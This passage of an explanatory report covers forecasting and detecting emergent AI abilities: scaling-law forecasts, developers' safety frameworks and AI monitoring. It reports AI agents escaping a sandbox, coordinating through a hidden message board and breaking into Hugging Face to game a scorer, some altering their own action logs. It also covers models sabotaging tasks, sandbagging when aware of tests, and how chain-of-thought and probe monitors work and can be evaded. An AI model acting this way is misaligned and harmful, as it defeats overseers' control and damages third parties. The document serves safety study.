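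They assume that a model's score stays flat until its loss on ordinary text, $L$, falls below a threshold $E$, and then rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, $D$:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\left(E(D) - L,\ 0\right) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{a} + C$$

After fitting the constants, they set $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt and read off $E$.

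The researchers fitted this formula to checkpoints of a language model with 3 billion weights and compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests (general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar), the forecast threshold was within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss, of the true one. They then withheld the better checkpoints to test how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts on general knowledge and mathematics worked with about a quarter of the computing power of the first model that had the ability (factors of 4.3 and 3.9), but those on common sense and grammar needed about half (factors of 1.9 and 2.3). Forecasts from weaker checkpoints failed, some by a wide margin, and in mathematics one failed forecast lay between two successful ones.

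These were forecasts of results that already existed, and the researchers compared several versions of their formula on the same four tests. A stricter check would be to forecast the performance of a model that nobody had trained. They made one such forecast, for a hard programming test on which the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a larger model of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to check this on. On their scale, 0.15 nats separates 70 billion weights from 325 billion, a factor of about 4.6. A forecast that is off by 0.1 nats could therefore count as accurate and still be wrong about model size by a factor of nearly three.

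Snell and colleagues forecast few-shot scores, which mix what a model already knows with what it picks up from the prompt. They did not test their method on learning to learn. Fine-tuning on a single task also stores that task in the weights, whereas forecasting learning to learn would need fine-tuning on many different tasks and a score for improvement between attempts. They suspect their method may work less well when a model has to combine many skills, as agents do. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that was coming anyway or brings out an ability the model already has.

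### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model fixed and increases the number of queries. A developer may see no harmful answer in a thousand test queries before release, but users will send the model billions. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, Jones and colleagues replace a yes-or-no result with a probability. They estimate how likely the model is to produce the behaviour in response to each query, even if it doesn't do so in the test.

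They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest queries, the score that one query in $n$ exceeds should approximately follow

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. For example, suppose the riskiest query in a hundred produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest in a thousand produces it 1% of the time. The line then predicts about 4.6% for the riskiest in ten thousand and 13% for the riskiest in a hundred thousand.

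Most of the tests concerned instructions for making dangerous substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. In another test, the researchers used the forecasts to decide which of two models would find the more dangerous queries on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer.

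The forecasts extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, far less than the gap between a test and billions of real queries. Each forecast depends on only ten scores, so it can change a good deal depending on which queries are in the test. The method also relies on later queries resembling earlier ones, but someone trying to misuse a model will adapt to its answers.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on harmful instructions and multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power, not on learning to learn. The method can't forecast when a future model will acquire an ability, but it might help show whether an existing model already learns within a task on rare occasions. A tester could run the model through many series of games, estimate for each series how often the model improves as a learner would, and extrapolate to a larger number of series. The forecast would apply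 only to games like those in the test, and learning to learn matters most when the games are different.

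## How AI developers look for unexpected abilities before and after release

Nobody can yet forecast reliably when a large model will learn to learn, so developers have to look for new abilities as they appear. They test models during and after training and monitor what the models do in use. Most of this work concerns abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, so learning to learn matters only indirectly.

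### What the companies' rules cover

Large developers publish frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous and explain what they plan to do when a model acquires one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and to models that could replace the few experts able to develop new ones. Another applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later catastrophe more likely. The last applies to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

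For now, Anthropic tests for this last threshold only in AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if AI made two years' normal progress in one year and automation was a plausible cause. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

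OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, as well as models that might undermine human control. Anthropic, unlike the other two companies, has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. None of the three listed learning to learn. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its Astra model had come close to the critical level for cyberattacks, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

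The companies therefore track what a model could do with an ability to learn, but not the ability itself. This makes sense because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether it acquired the knowledge in training or worked it out from its context. But a test in which the model attempts each task once, from a fresh start, measures only what it can do before any practice. If a developer tested only first attempts, a model that learns quickly, like the invented agent in the button game, could score well below a threshold that it would cross after a few hours of use.

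Anthropic also concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

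### One model from training to use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the stages a new model now goes through. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally it goes to customers. The model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage.

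OpenAI starts testing models before training ends. After a serious incident in July 2026, it promised to test checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), including those it never intends to release. It looks for behaviour such as deception, cheating and attempts to get around security. Depending on how severe a finding is, OpenAI plans to contain the model at once, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It concedes that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

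To find out how capable a checkpoint is, testers need to bring out its best performance, which is called elicitation. In its tests of hacking ability, OpenAI switches off safeguards that would block dangerous requests and sometimes lets the model reason for far longer than its products allow. These tests measure what the model can do, which may be very different from what it usually does. In one such test, models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that customers get.

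External review is less well established. Anthropic requires a full external review of its risk reports only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly. The company calls this an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews.

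At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the protections are adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead is largely that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders advises the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

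Developers don't always pause development when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under the current policy, it promises a delay if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In cases the policy doesn't cover, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

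Developers continue testing after a release decision. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. OpenAI monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use in which the model has access to tools.

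### Searching for abilities nobody listed

Tests for known dangers are poorly suited to finding an ability that nobody thought of. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune instead had one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject", to attempt. The same model can serve as both.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that the method counted as interestingly new, about one for every four rounds. The researchers used software to group the tasks by description and found 25 clusters, ranging from Sudoku and word puzzles to debugging programs and interpreting legal texts. They also ran the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, with different models as scientist and subject.

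The number of tasks shows how widely the method searched, not how many unexpected abilities it found. A wide search also produces false alarms. If the model fails 1,000 tasks and an automatic judge wrongly passes 3% of them, the developer will have a list of 30 apparent abilities that the model lacks, and these may be among the most surprising results. Repeating the tasks marked as passed would remove some of these errors, but not those where the judge makes the same mistake every time. People therefore have to check the results, and the researchers included a human evaluation of the GPT-4o run.

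The scientist can also miss abilities that it doesn't come up with a test for. To search for learning between attempts, a developer could have the scientist invent games with hidden rules, run the subject through each one several times with the usual memory control, and look for improvement instead of success.

OpenAI uses a narrower kind of automated search. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape the company's sandboxes, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. False alarms are easier to recognise here because an engineer can check whether a message got through. The company has also searched records of millions of past runs for misbehaviour it missed at the time. By the time of this search, its staff knew much better what to look for.

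### Why a test can miss an ability

Testers sometimes don't try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several answers. Extra tries can make a large difference on problems that a model rarely solves the first time. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, but it began to track such gaps and extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush.

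The same review found that the tests in one field had not been designed to establish a margin for a sixfold increase in scale, which Anthropic's policy at the time called for. The company said its techniques couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence, and it relied on rough predictions instead.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as lying to users or secretly sabotaging a task. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models in the study often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that they took fewer covert actions when they were aware of one. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Developers can make their tests more realistic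 and check the results against records of ordinary work. OpenAI, for example, audits its current internal traffic, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose if, for instance, it had read that a high score would delay its release. Its written reasoning may reveal this. Testers can also look for odd patterns, such as wrong answers to easy questions but correct answers to harder ones of the same kind, or fine-tune the model on a few examples of the task. If its score then jumps to a high level, it probably had most of the ability already, although fine-tuning can also teach a model something new.

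Finally, the tasks can be too short. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, reported in 2026 that its tasks no longer gave reliable results for the most capable models. If the longest task in a test takes a person a day, the test can't distinguish a model that could manage a week's work from one that could manage a month's. Longer tasks solve the problem but are expensive, since somebody has to do each one to find out how long it takes.

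Some tasks have no solution. ExploitGym tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of its 898 tasks went unsolved by every model, and its creators have said that some may be impossible. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect model would score 78%. The unsolvable tasks also had a more serious effect in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents looked for other ways to get a passing score.

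### The Hugging Face incident

While working on ExploitGym, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took a long time to realise what was happening, even though its staff had seen earlier signs. The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages, which OpenAI had given them to install programs without internet access.

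| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the store, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop |
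| 5 July | After the store has crashed, staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and they take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | Another security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
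| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and stops the tests |

OpenAI made the connection 69 days after the first note and 23 days after an alert led its staff to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says some of them could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. The alarms partly worked, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise that the agents' communication was important.

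The agents' cooperation was the most unexpected part of the incident. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. The agents developed shared signals, such as HOLD and VETO, to coordinate. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

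The impossible tasks seem to have prompted this behaviour. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board, so a shorter test would probably have shown less of this behaviour.

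OpenAI describes the agents as trying to get the solutions to the tasks from Hugging Face, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR based its account on a large number of messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But the investigators mostly covered a single week and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions.

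Training partly explains the activity. Redwood Research attributes only about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. An internal research model was responsible for most of the rest. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, communicating through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels, and the training algorithm reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI never meant to release this model, so a policy of testing only before release would not have covered it.

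The incident is evidence of unexpected behaviour, but it does not prove that the agents had learned to learn. The agents used information that others had found, and METR says that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. The message board worked as a memory outside the networks, much as notes did for Astra in ARC-AGI-3, but nobody measured how much the board improved the agents' performance. To do that, testers would have to give some new agents the full board, others an empty one and others a board full of notes about unrelated tasks, and compare the results. The agents' readiness to use such a board also came partly from the outer learning process, which had earlier changed their weights.

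METR has since called for independent investigations into what causes such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it had emerged suddenly. They would need the developer's training records to answer either question.

### Reading what the model writes

Current language models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored this text mainly when employees used its models for coding, and less in research. It now monitors all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations of its frontier models.

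NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system in which small probes first check a model's activations for signs of trouble. OpenAI makes the probes sensitive and accepts some false alarms as a result. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity the probes cleared for further review. If the probes missed 200 real cases, this sample would contain about ten of them. That would be enough to reveal a gap in what the probes detect, but most of the missed cases would still go uncaught.

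Next, another AI model checks the agent's recent reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. Frontier training runs skip the probes and go directly to this reviewer. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can check the test's purpose and run code to examine the evidence. The most serious alerts go to people at any time of day. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In November 2026, OpenAI also announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news.

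All this takes about 20% more computing power, Constantin reports. OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had built the system after studying the same incident. A case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it only after it had got out, but within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The figures for both cases come from OpenAI.

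The approach depends on models writing down what they are about to do. In the July incident they did this very openly, even when they planned to deceive the scorer. Some also tried to alter the records of their own actions, which could mislead a monitor that relies on those records. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the records it evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records.

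Penalising a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating can make monitoring less effective, because the model may stop mentioning cheating but continue to do it. OpenAI therefore has to use its monitors without rewarding models for evading them. It has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

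These monitors are designed to detect misconduct, so they would miss a harmless new ability. If a model began to learn unfamiliar games twice as fast as its predecessor, the monitors would flag the model only if it broke a rule while playing. A developer would have to measure such a change separately, for example by freezing each checkpoint's weights and testing it on the same series of new games.

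In a proposal that InfoCom reported in December 2026, OpenAI's leaders instead suggest a very general measure of ability. They want developers to agree on shared limits, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model goes past one. For the first limit, the proof would centre on whether people can still monitor the model. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, in combination with other tests. If $L$ is the model's average loss per token, measured in nats, then

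$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity probably also doesn't reflect much of what a model learns by trying things out, since developers calculate it on existing text, not on the results of the model's own actions.
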